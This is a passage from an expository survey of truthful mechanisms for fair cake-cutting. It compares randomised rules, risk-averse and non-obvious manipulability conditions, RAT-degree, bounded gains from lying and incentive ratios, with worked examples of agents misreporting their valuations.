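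A similar gap exists for indivisible goods, where fairness often means guaranteeing each agent a fraction of her *maximin share*, which is the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. Ma and colleagues give a rule that is strategyproof in expectation and always gives every agent at least a sixth of this share. They cite a theorem that, with two agents, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee each agent a fixed fraction of this share as the number of goods grows.

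### A randomised query protocol

Randomisation also helps when the organiser can only ask agents to mark and evaluate pieces. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) presents randomisation as one way around Brânzei and Miltersen's dictatorship theorem. Brânzei and Miltersen also found randomised protocols that are strategyproof in expectation and approximately fair.

Their protocol approximates the equal-value rule. For any error ε > 0, it uses on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon$ queries to find *n* pieces that each honest agent values at between 1/*n* − ε and 1/*n* + ε, then assigns them at random. With ten agents and ε = 0.001, every honest agent gets between 9.9% and 10.1% of the cake's value, and $n^2/\varepsilon$ is 100,000.

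The error is unavoidable if the number of queries must depend only on *n*, because, as *On Hierarchies of Fairness Notions in Cake Cutting* (2025) notes, no protocol can find an exact equal-value division within such a bound. The error affects fairness but not incentives, since each agent is still equally likely to get any piece.

For the same reason, public answers do no harm here. A lie may change the others' later answers and therefore the cuts, but the liar's expected value is still exactly 1/*n*.

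### Attitudes to risk

Strategyproofness in expectation assumes that agents care only about their average value, though real people may dislike risk or seek it out. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) describes the property as ordinary strategyproofness for risk-neutral agents.

Risk-averse agents have no reason to lie under these rules. Under both the equal-value rule and Constrained Serial Dictatorship, an honest agent's value is certain, while a lie gives her at most the same value on average and may add risk. Mossel and Tamuz's offers also work for risk-averse agents, because whichever division the rule draws, an honest agent gets either a piece she prefers to 1/*n* or a certain 1/*n*.

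An agent who likes risk may gain by lying. Suppose agent 1 in the table of hidden breakpoints needs server time worth at least 0.45 to finish a job, and anything less is useless to her. If she reports truthfully, she gets 3/8, which is never enough. If she reports a flat density, she has an even chance of getting 1/2 and finishing the job. Only a universally truthful rule removes this incentive to lie, and for two agents such a rule cannot guarantee proportional shares in every outcome.

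### Trust in the draw

Agents must also believe that the draw is fair and that nobody knows the result in advance. If agent 1 learns before reporting that she will get the left-hand slices, she can hide her breakpoint and gain just as she did under the fixed order. The organiser should therefore collect all the reports before making the draw. Under Mossel and Tamuz's rule, honesty is best for every possible offer, so the organiser can announce the offered division beforehand. The organiser must still keep the later assignment of equal-value pieces secret.

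How much a rigged draw can hurt an honest agent depends on the rule. If the whole cake goes to a random agent, whoever controls the draw chooses who gets it. Under the equal-value rule, an honest agent values all the pieces equally, so she still gets 1/*n* even if the organiser chooses who gets which piece. Constrained Serial Dictatorship protects her in the same way, because the placement of the shares doesn't affect her value. Rigging the draw under these two rules helps only an agent who has lied.

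Randomness also lets a rule give all agents the same chances when they report the same density. Mossel and Tamuz point out that a deterministic rule must still give these agents different pieces, so it has to arbitrarily favour some agents' places in the order.

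## Weaker conditions than strategyproofness

Any deterministic rule that guarantees two agents proportional shares will sometimes let one of them gain by lying. An organiser can still try to make such lies hard to find, risky or barely worthwhile.

Game theorists often ask only that honesty be a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by lying as long as the others are honest. Bu and colleagues show that this condition is no weaker than strategyproofness here if it must hold on every profile. Suppose agent 1 can gain by lying when agent 2 reports the density *g*. The rule depends only on the reports, so agent 1 gains just as much when *g* is agent 2's true density. Agent 2 is then being honest, so honesty is not an equilibrium on that profile.

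Auction theorists often assume that each bidder has a probability distribution over the other bidders' valuations, and require honesty to be best on average. Bu and colleagues see no natural distribution over step functions. The conditions below need no distribution, because they assume that an agent knows nothing about the others' densities.

### Four conditions, tested on cut-and-choose

For an agent *i* and a possible lie, let *H* be her true value for the piece she gets by reporting honestly and *L* her true value for the piece she gets by lying. Both values depend on the other agents' reports. Each condition in the table forbids a certain kind of lie.

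| Condition | Proposed by | No agent may have a lie for which |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Brams, Jones and Klamler | *L* > *H* whatever the others report |
| Risk-averse | Bu and colleagues | *L* ≥ *H* whatever the others report, and *L* > *H* for some reports |
| Proportionally risk-averse | Bu and colleagues | *L* ≥ $\tfrac1n V_i([0,1])$ whatever the others report, and *L* > *H* for some reports |
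| Non-obvious manipulability | Troyan and Morrill | *L* > *H* for some reports, and the lie has a better worst case or a better best case than honesty |

A lie is *safe* if *L* is never below *H*, and a rule is risk-averse truthful if no safe lie is profitable. The proportionally risk-averse condition also requires the rule to be proportional. The worst and best cases are the infimum and supremum over everything the others could report.

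Under cut-and-choose, only the cutter can gain by lying. If she has a flat density and moves the cut from 0.5 to 0.99, she gets 0.99 when the chooser prefers the right-hand piece and 0.01 when the chooser prefers the left. Because she may lose, the lie violates neither the maximin nor the risk-averse condition, and because 0.01 is below her fair share, it does not violate the proportionally risk-averse condition either. The same holds for any lie that produces two pieces she values unequally. But cut-and-choose is obviously manipulable, because the most she can get is 0.99 with this lie and 0.5 if she is honest.

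Chen and colleagues call the maximin condition "strikingly weak", and every proportional rule meets it. To prove this, Bu and colleagues suppose that all the other agents report agent *i*'s true density. A proportional rule must then give each of them at least 1/*n* of the cake's value by that density, which leaves at most 1/*n* for agent *i*, whatever she reports. She would get at least 1/*n* by reporting truthfully, so no lie is better in every case.

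The same argument shows that under a proportional rule, no lie has a better worst case than honesty. Such a rule is therefore obviously manipulable only if some profitable lie has a better best case than honesty. If honest agents always get exactly 1/*n*, every profitable lie has a better best case, so the rule is obviously manipulable unless it is strategyproof.

### Shifting the order from one interval to the next

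The equal-split rule fails the risk-averse condition because agent 1 always gets the leftmost slice of an interval and can safely hide any downward step in its valuation. Bu and colleagues fix this by rotating the order of the agents. The first interval goes to agents 1, 2, …, *n* from left to right, and the order shifts by one place in each later interval, so the second might go to agents 2, 3, …, *n*, 1. Each agent still gets 1/*n* of every interval, and the allocation remains envy-free.

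Suppose again that agent 1 has density 1 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half. If agent 2 reports a flat density, agent 1 still raises her value from 3/8 to 1/2 by hiding her breakpoint. But if agent 2 reports a breakpoint at 1/4, the same lie leaves two intervals, and agent 1 receives the left half of the shorter one and the right half of the longer one. These pieces, [0, 1/8] and [5/8, 1], are worth only 5/16 to her, less than her fair share of 3/8.

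The general proof constructs a similar accident for every lie that could help. As under the fixed order, agent *i* can profit from a lie only if it hides a true breakpoint *t*. Suppose her density rises from *l* to *r* at *t*.

1. Choose a short interval from *t* − ε to *t* + (*n* − 1)ε that contains none of her other breakpoints, true or invented.
2. Let the other agents report breakpoints at both ends of this interval and at all her other true breakpoints, but none inside the interval.
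3. Let them report enough extra breakpoints further left to make agent *i* first in the order on this interval.

She then gets [*t* − ε, *t*], worth *l*ε, and falls short of 1/*n* of the interval's value by

$$\frac{l+(n-1)r}{n}\,\varepsilon-l\varepsilon=\frac{(n-1)(r-l)}{n}\,\varepsilon>0.$$

The agent's density is constant on each of the other intervals, so she gets exactly 1/*n* of each, and her total is below her fair share. If her density falls at *t*, the mirrored construction puts her last. The rule is therefore proportionally risk-averse truthful.

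The guaranteed loss may be tiny, since it shrinks with ε, while the gain on other profiles may be large. The condition requires only that a loss be possible, so an agent who is fairly sure that the others have flat densities could still take the risk.

### Why the moving-knife procedure fails

The shifting-order rule hands out many slices, whereas the moving-knife procedure of Dubins and Spanier gives every agent a single interval. Each agent marks the point where the cake to its left is worth 1/*n* of the whole to her, and the agent with the leftmost mark takes the piece up to it. The remaining agents repeat this from the cut, each marking off another 1/*n* of the whole cake's value, until only one agent is left, who gets the rest.

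Bu and colleagues found a safe and profitable lie under this procedure. Suppose there are three agents and agent 1 has a flat density but reports height 3/2 on [0, 1/6], height 1/2 on [1/6, 1/3] and height 1 on the rest. The exaggeration on the first sixth cancels the understatement on the second, so her reported value for [0, 1/3] is still a third of the cake. But an interval that starts strictly inside [0, 1/3] must be longer than 1/3 to have the same reported value.

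Suppose agent 2 wants only [0, 1/3] and agent 3 wants only [1/3, 1]. Agent 2 takes [0, 1/9]. If agent 1 is honest, she then takes [1/9, 4/9], a length of 0.333. If she lies, she takes [1/9, 1/2], a length of 0.389.

The lie is safe because, under her reported valuation, every interval worth a third of the cake has length at least 1/3. If she would come first or second by being honest, she would get exactly 1/3, and she gets at least that by lying. If she would come last by being honest, she also comes last by lying, because the lie never moves her marks to the left, and she gets the same piece.

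For each left-to-right order of the agents, the *equitability procedure* of Brams, Jones and Klamler finds the cuts that give everyone the same fraction of her own value, then picks the order with the largest fraction. Brams, Jones and Klamler stated that a liar may end up with less than 1/*n*, which is a stronger property than the plain risk-averse condition. Bu and colleagues disprove this by showing that an agent with a flat density who reports the false density above always keeps her fair share and sometimes gains. Bu and colleagues do not know whether the procedure meets the plain condition.

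### Marking every piece in advance

The lie against the moving knife works because an agent's later marks depend on where earlier agents cut. Bu and colleagues remove this dependence while keeping connected pieces:

1. Each agent's report determines *n* − 1 marks, which divide the cake into *n* intervals of equal value to her.
2. In round *j*, the rule compares the *j*th marks of the remaining agents. The agent whose mark is leftmost gets everything from the previous cut to that mark.
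3. After *n* − 1 rounds, the last agent gets the rest.

Every honest agent gets at least 1/*n*. An agent served in round *j* was still waiting in round *j* − 1, so her mark *j* − 1 was at or to the right of that round's cut. Her piece therefore contains the whole interval between her marks *j* − 1 and *j*. The last agent's piece contains her last interval for the same reason.

In the example, agent 1's marks are at 1/3 and 2/3 whether she reports a flat density or the false one, so the lie has no effect. Agent 2 again takes [0, 1/9], and agent 1 then gets everything up to her second mark. Her piece has length 0.556, well above what she got from either report under the moving knife.

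For hungry agents, the rule is proportionally risk-averse truthful. A lie matters only if it moves a mark. Let the *j*th mark be the first that moves, and suppose that in each earlier round another agent cuts just to the left of agent *i*'s mark.

- If the lie moves mark *j* to the left, she may be served in round *j* with a piece that stops short of her true mark. Its value is below 1/*n* if the previous cut was close enough to her mark.
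- If the lie moves mark *j* to the right, another agent may take the piece up to just before the false mark. The cake that remains is then worth less than *n* − *j* fair shares to her, and the others can cut it so that every piece is worth less than 1/*n*.

An agent who doesn't want some parts of the cake may have several possible positions for a mark, and she can gain by getting the rule to choose one that suits her. Bu and colleagues prevent this by giving each agent exactly one of her own *n* intervals and discarding the gaps. This version works for all step functions, but it throws away cake that people want. An honest agent also never gets more than 1/*n*, so the rule becomes obviously manipulable.

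### Which rules meet which conditions

In the Even–Paz procedure, each agent marks the point that divides the cake's value in the ratio ⌊*n*/2⌋ to ⌈*n*/2⌉. The procedure cuts at a middle mark, assigns the agents with earlier marks to the left part and the others to the right part, and repeats the process in each part. In Josué Ortega and Erel Segal-Halevi's version of the moving knife, each remaining agent marks an equal share of the *remaining* cake, so when two agents are left, each marks half of it.

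All the rules in the table are proportional, so they all meet the maximin condition.

| Rule | Risk-averse | Proportionally risk-averse | Not obviously manipulable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | yes | yes | no |
| Equal split, fixed order | no | no | no |
| Equal split, shifting order | yes | yes | no |
| Moving knife, Dubins–Spanier | no | no | yes |
| Moving knife, Ortega–Segal-Halevi | if agents are hungry | no | yes |
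| Even–Paz | if agents are hungry | no | yes |
| Equitability procedure | unknown | no | yes |
| Marks in advance, hungry agents | yes | yes | yes |
| Marks in advance, gaps discarded | yes | yes | no |

For agents who are not hungry, the two conditional entries depend on how the procedure breaks ties between possible marks.

Three of these rules separate all the conditions. The Dubins–Spanier moving knife meets the maximin condition and is not obviously manipulable, but it fails both risk-averse conditions. The shifting-order rule meets the maximin condition and both risk-averse conditions, but it is obviously manipulable. If agent 1 wants only the first 1/*n* of the cake, an honest report always gives her 1/*n* of that piece, while a flat report gives her the whole piece when the others also report flat densities.

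The Ortega–Segal-Halevi procedure separates the two risk-averse conditions. In the three-agent example, after agent 2 takes [0, 1/9], an honest agent 1 gets [1/9, 5/9], a length of 0.444. Reporting the false density moves her mark to 7/12 and increases that length to 0.472. But if agent 3's mark were at 0.57, the lie would let agent 3 take a piece before her and leave her with 0.43. The lie can therefore leave her worse off than honesty would, but never with less than 1/3.

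The table assumes that all agents report their densities at once. Ortega and Segal-Halevi proved that the Dubins–Spanier procedure becomes obviously manipulable if agents answer questions in turn, and they designed their own version of the procedure to avoid this.

### How much a safe liar must know

The risk-averse conditions assume that an agent knows nothing about the others, whereas strategyproofness also covers an agent who knows everything about them. Hartman and colleagues grade rules between these extremes by their *RAT-degree* (for "risk-avoiding truthfulness"). This is the smallest number *k* for which an agent who knows the reports of some *k* other agents can have a safe and profitable lie. "Safe" now means that the lie cannot hurt her whatever the remaining agents report. If there is no such *k*, the degree is *n*.

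A rule has degree *n* exactly when it is strategyproof, and degree at least 1 exactly when it is risk-averse truthful. With two agents, the degree can only be 0, 1 or 2, so these two conditions determine it.

| Rule | Fairness | Pareto optimal | RAT-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each interval to the agent who reports the greatest height | none | yes | 0 |
| The same, after rescaling all reports to a total value of 1 | none | yes | 1, for *n* ≥ 3 |
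| Equal split, fixed order | envy-free | no | 0 |
| Equal split, shifting order | envy-free | no | *n* − 1 |
| Marks in advance, or Ortega–Segal-Halevi, hungry agents | proportional, connected pieces | no | 1 |
| Best proportional allocation for a volatile order of agents | proportional | yes | *n* − 1 |

The shifting-order rule has a high degree because an agent must know every other agent's report to lie safely. A single agent whose report she doesn't know can add breakpoints that change her place in the order on every interval where she hides something.

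The connected rules are much easier to manipulate. Suppose three agents mark their pieces in advance, agent 1 has a flat density, and she knows that agent 2 wants only [0.98, 1]. Agent 2's marks are then so far right that agent 1 always goes before her. Agent 1 can keep her first mark at 1/3 and move her second from 2/3 to 0.97 by claiming that the last two thirds of her value lie in [0.96, 0.98]. If agent 3 goes first, agent 1's piece runs from agent 3's first mark to 0.97 instead of 2/3. Otherwise she gets [0, 1/3], as she would by reporting truthfully. Hartman and colleagues leave open whether any proportional rule with connected pieces has degree 2 or more.

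#### A proportional and Pareto optimal rule

For two agents, no strategyproof and Pareto-optimal rule can guarantee any positive level of fairness. Hartman and colleagues show that a proportional and Pareto-optimal rule can have degree *n* − 1, the highest possible without strategyproofness. Their rule orders the agents based on their reports. From all proportional allocations, it selects those that are best for the first agent, then from these the ones best for the second, and so on. The rule runs in polynomial time.

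The order has to be *volatile*, which means that for any change in one agent's report, any other agent and any two orders, the other agent has a possible report for which the change switches the first order to the second. The rule writes the greatest height in all the reports as a binary number and decodes it into the name of an agent, the position of a digit in that agent's report, and two numbers *a* and *b*. If the digit is *s*, the rule uses order number *a*·*s* + *b*, counted modulo *n*!. An agent whose report agent *i* does not know may therefore have reported a density that puts *i* first if she is honest and last if she lies. If that agent's tastes are close to her own, *i* gets a less valuable piece when she loses first place.

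This protection is artificial, because an agent who knew all the reports could put herself first by multiplying her density by a suitable number, which leaves her preferences unchanged. The rule must also accept heights of any size. Hartman and colleagues remark about a similar rule for indivisible goods that, if reports had a maximum, that number might encode an order that favours some agent, who could then gain by reporting it.

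A more natural candidate is the market rule, which is envy-free as well as Pareto optimal. Hartman and colleagues conjecture that its degree is also *n* − 1, but they could not prove it.

### Limiting the gain

A designer can also limit how much an agent gains by lying, instead of making lies risky. Menon and Larson call a rule *ε-strategyproof* if no lie raises an agent's value by more than ε, where the whole cake is worth 1 to each agent. Every proportional rule satisfies this with ε = 1 − 1/*n*, because an honest agent gets at least 1/*n* and nobody can get more than 1. The Even–Paz procedure does no better than this for two or three agents, since a lie can gain up to 1/2 with two agents and up to 2/3 with three. For six or more agents, no lie under Even–Paz gains more than 1 − 2/*n*.

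Menon and Larson improve the procedure for two and three agents by dividing the middle part of the cake separately. With two agents, each marks the point that splits the cake into two pieces of equal value to them. The agent with the earlier mark gets the cake to the left of that mark, and the other agent gets the cake to the right of the later mark. The two then divide the part between the marks using the ordinary Even–Paz procedure.

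To bound the gain, suppose agent 1 has the earlier mark, and let *v* be her value for everything to the left of agent 2's mark. If she is honest, she gets 1/2 plus at least half of the middle part, which is worth *v* − 1/2 to her. Her total is at least

$$\frac12+\frac12\left(v-\frac12\right)=\frac14+\frac v2 .$$

If she lies but keeps her mark to the left of agent 2's, she gets at most *v*, so her gain is at most *v*/2 − 1/4, which never exceeds 1/4. If she moves her mark past agent 2's, she gets only cake to the right of his mark, worth 1 − *v*, which is at most 1/2. The argument for the agent with the later mark is symmetric. With three agents, the limit on the gain falls from 2/3 to 5/9, but with four or more, the change does not improve the limit. The drawback is that pieces are no longer connected.

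This limit no longer holds if, after the division, the agents hand over any cake that is worthless to them, although this seems like a harmless improvement. In Menon and Larson's example, agent 1 wants only the right half of the cake, while agent 2 values [0, 0.5] at 0.5 and [0.8, 1] at 0.5. If agent 2 is honest, she gets the left half and nothing else of value. If she pretends to value [0.5, 0.8], she can move her mark to 0.8, so that she gets [0.8, 1] and agent 1 gets [0, 0.75]. Agent 1 then gives her [0, 0.5], which raises her value from 0.5 to 1. The smallest ε that a proportional rule can achieve is an open problem.

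#### The incentive ratio

Another measure is the *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which an agent can multiply its value by lying. It does not depend on how we scale the densities. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (2023) establishes this ratio for several rules.

| Rule | Number of agents | Incentive ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any proportional rule | *n* | at most *n* |
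| Any envy-free rule with connected pieces | *n* | of order *n* |
| Market rule | any | 2 |
| Partial Allocation | any | between 1.44 and 2.72 |
| An envy-free rule from the 2023 paper | 2 | 4/3 |
| Menon and Larson's procedure | 2 | 4/3 |

The market rule's bound of 2 is the most useful entry because it does not grow with the number of agents. Proportionality already implies the same bound for two agents, but for ten agents it only implies a bound of 10. The market rule's ratio is also 2 when the goods are fixed in advance, so letting agents lie about breakpoints does not raise the worst case.

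The Partial Allocation rule of Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel is strategyproof for fixed goods. It starts with the market allocation and withholds part of each agent's share, withholding more from agents whose presence harms the others more. It is not strategyproof in cake-cutting, where its exact ratio lies somewhere between $e^{1/e}$ and *e*. A randomised version is strategyproof in expectation. The 2023 paper also gives rules between Partial Allocation and the market rule, which trade off incentives against the product of the agents' values.

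The last row of the table follows from the calculation above and is not a published theorem. An agent who lies gets at most *v*, whereas she would get at least 1/4 + *v*/2 by reporting honestly. The ratio of these bounds is largest at *v* = 1, where it is 4/3. For example, if the other agent values only a thin piece at the right-hand end, an agent with a flat density gets about 0.75 by reporting honestly and nearly 1 by placing her mark just to the left of his.

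### When every agent has a copy

Many rules that agents can manipulate in theory work well in practice, and economists often attribute this to the size of the market. Bei and colleagues apply this idea to cake-cutting by replacing each of *n* agents with *k* agents who have identical densities. They require only that honest reporting be a Nash equilibrium. With these copies, the condition is weaker than strategyproofness because it covers only profiles in which every true density occurs *k* times.

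If pieces may consist of many slices, adding one copy of each agent is enough to make truthful reporting an equilibrium under the equal-split rule. An agent who hides a breakpoint gains nothing, because her truthful copy still reports it and the rule still cuts there.

The copies need not be exact. If, for each breakpoint an agent hides, someone else reports one within a distance δ, then the wrongly merged strip is at most δ wide, and hiding that breakpoint gains her at most δ times the height of the step. This bound comes from a direct calculation, not a published theorem. For example, if two users sharing a day of server time have working hours that end five minutes apart, neither can gain much by hiding when hers end.

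For connected pieces, Bei and colleagues prove that under any envy-free rule, the gain from lying tends to zero as *k* grows. A liar's honest copies share her true density and must not envy her, so her piece is worth no more to her than the average piece in her group. One lie also barely changes the group's total. When there are many agents, nearly every piece falls within a single interval on which all densities are constant. Envy-freeness then makes each group's total close to what the market rule would give it, with or without the lie.

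This result is compatible with the incentive ratio of order *n* for envy-free rules with connected pieces, because that ratio is a worst case over profiles of *n* agents, whereas in a replicated economy every agent competes with many truthful agents who share her preferences.

### Is a small gain still a reason to lie?

Bu and colleagues object to any condition that only bounds how much an agent can gain by lying. They argue that an agent who can gain a little will still lie, and others may then lie in response. Another equilibrium may be more stable than honesty, so the organiser cannot predict what people will report. Bu and colleagues therefore prefer the risk-averse conditions.

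One reply is that lying is difficult in ways that the model leaves out. Hartman and colleagues argue that a would-be liar's main obstacle is learning the other agents' preferences, and a bound on the gain limits how much that information can be worth to her. This is convincing when the bound is 1% of the cake, but much less so when a lie can gain a quarter of the cake or double an agent's value.

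The risk-averse conditions have the opposite weakness, since they don't limit how much an agent can gain from a risky lie. Cut-and-choose meets both conditions, yet a well-informed cutter can nearly double her value. At least for two hungry agents, Menon and Larson's procedure limits every gain to a quarter of the cake and is also risk-averse truthful, as a direct check of two cases shows. A lie that moves an agent's first mark can leave her with less than half, and a lie that moves only her mark in the disputed middle can make her lose part of the middle.
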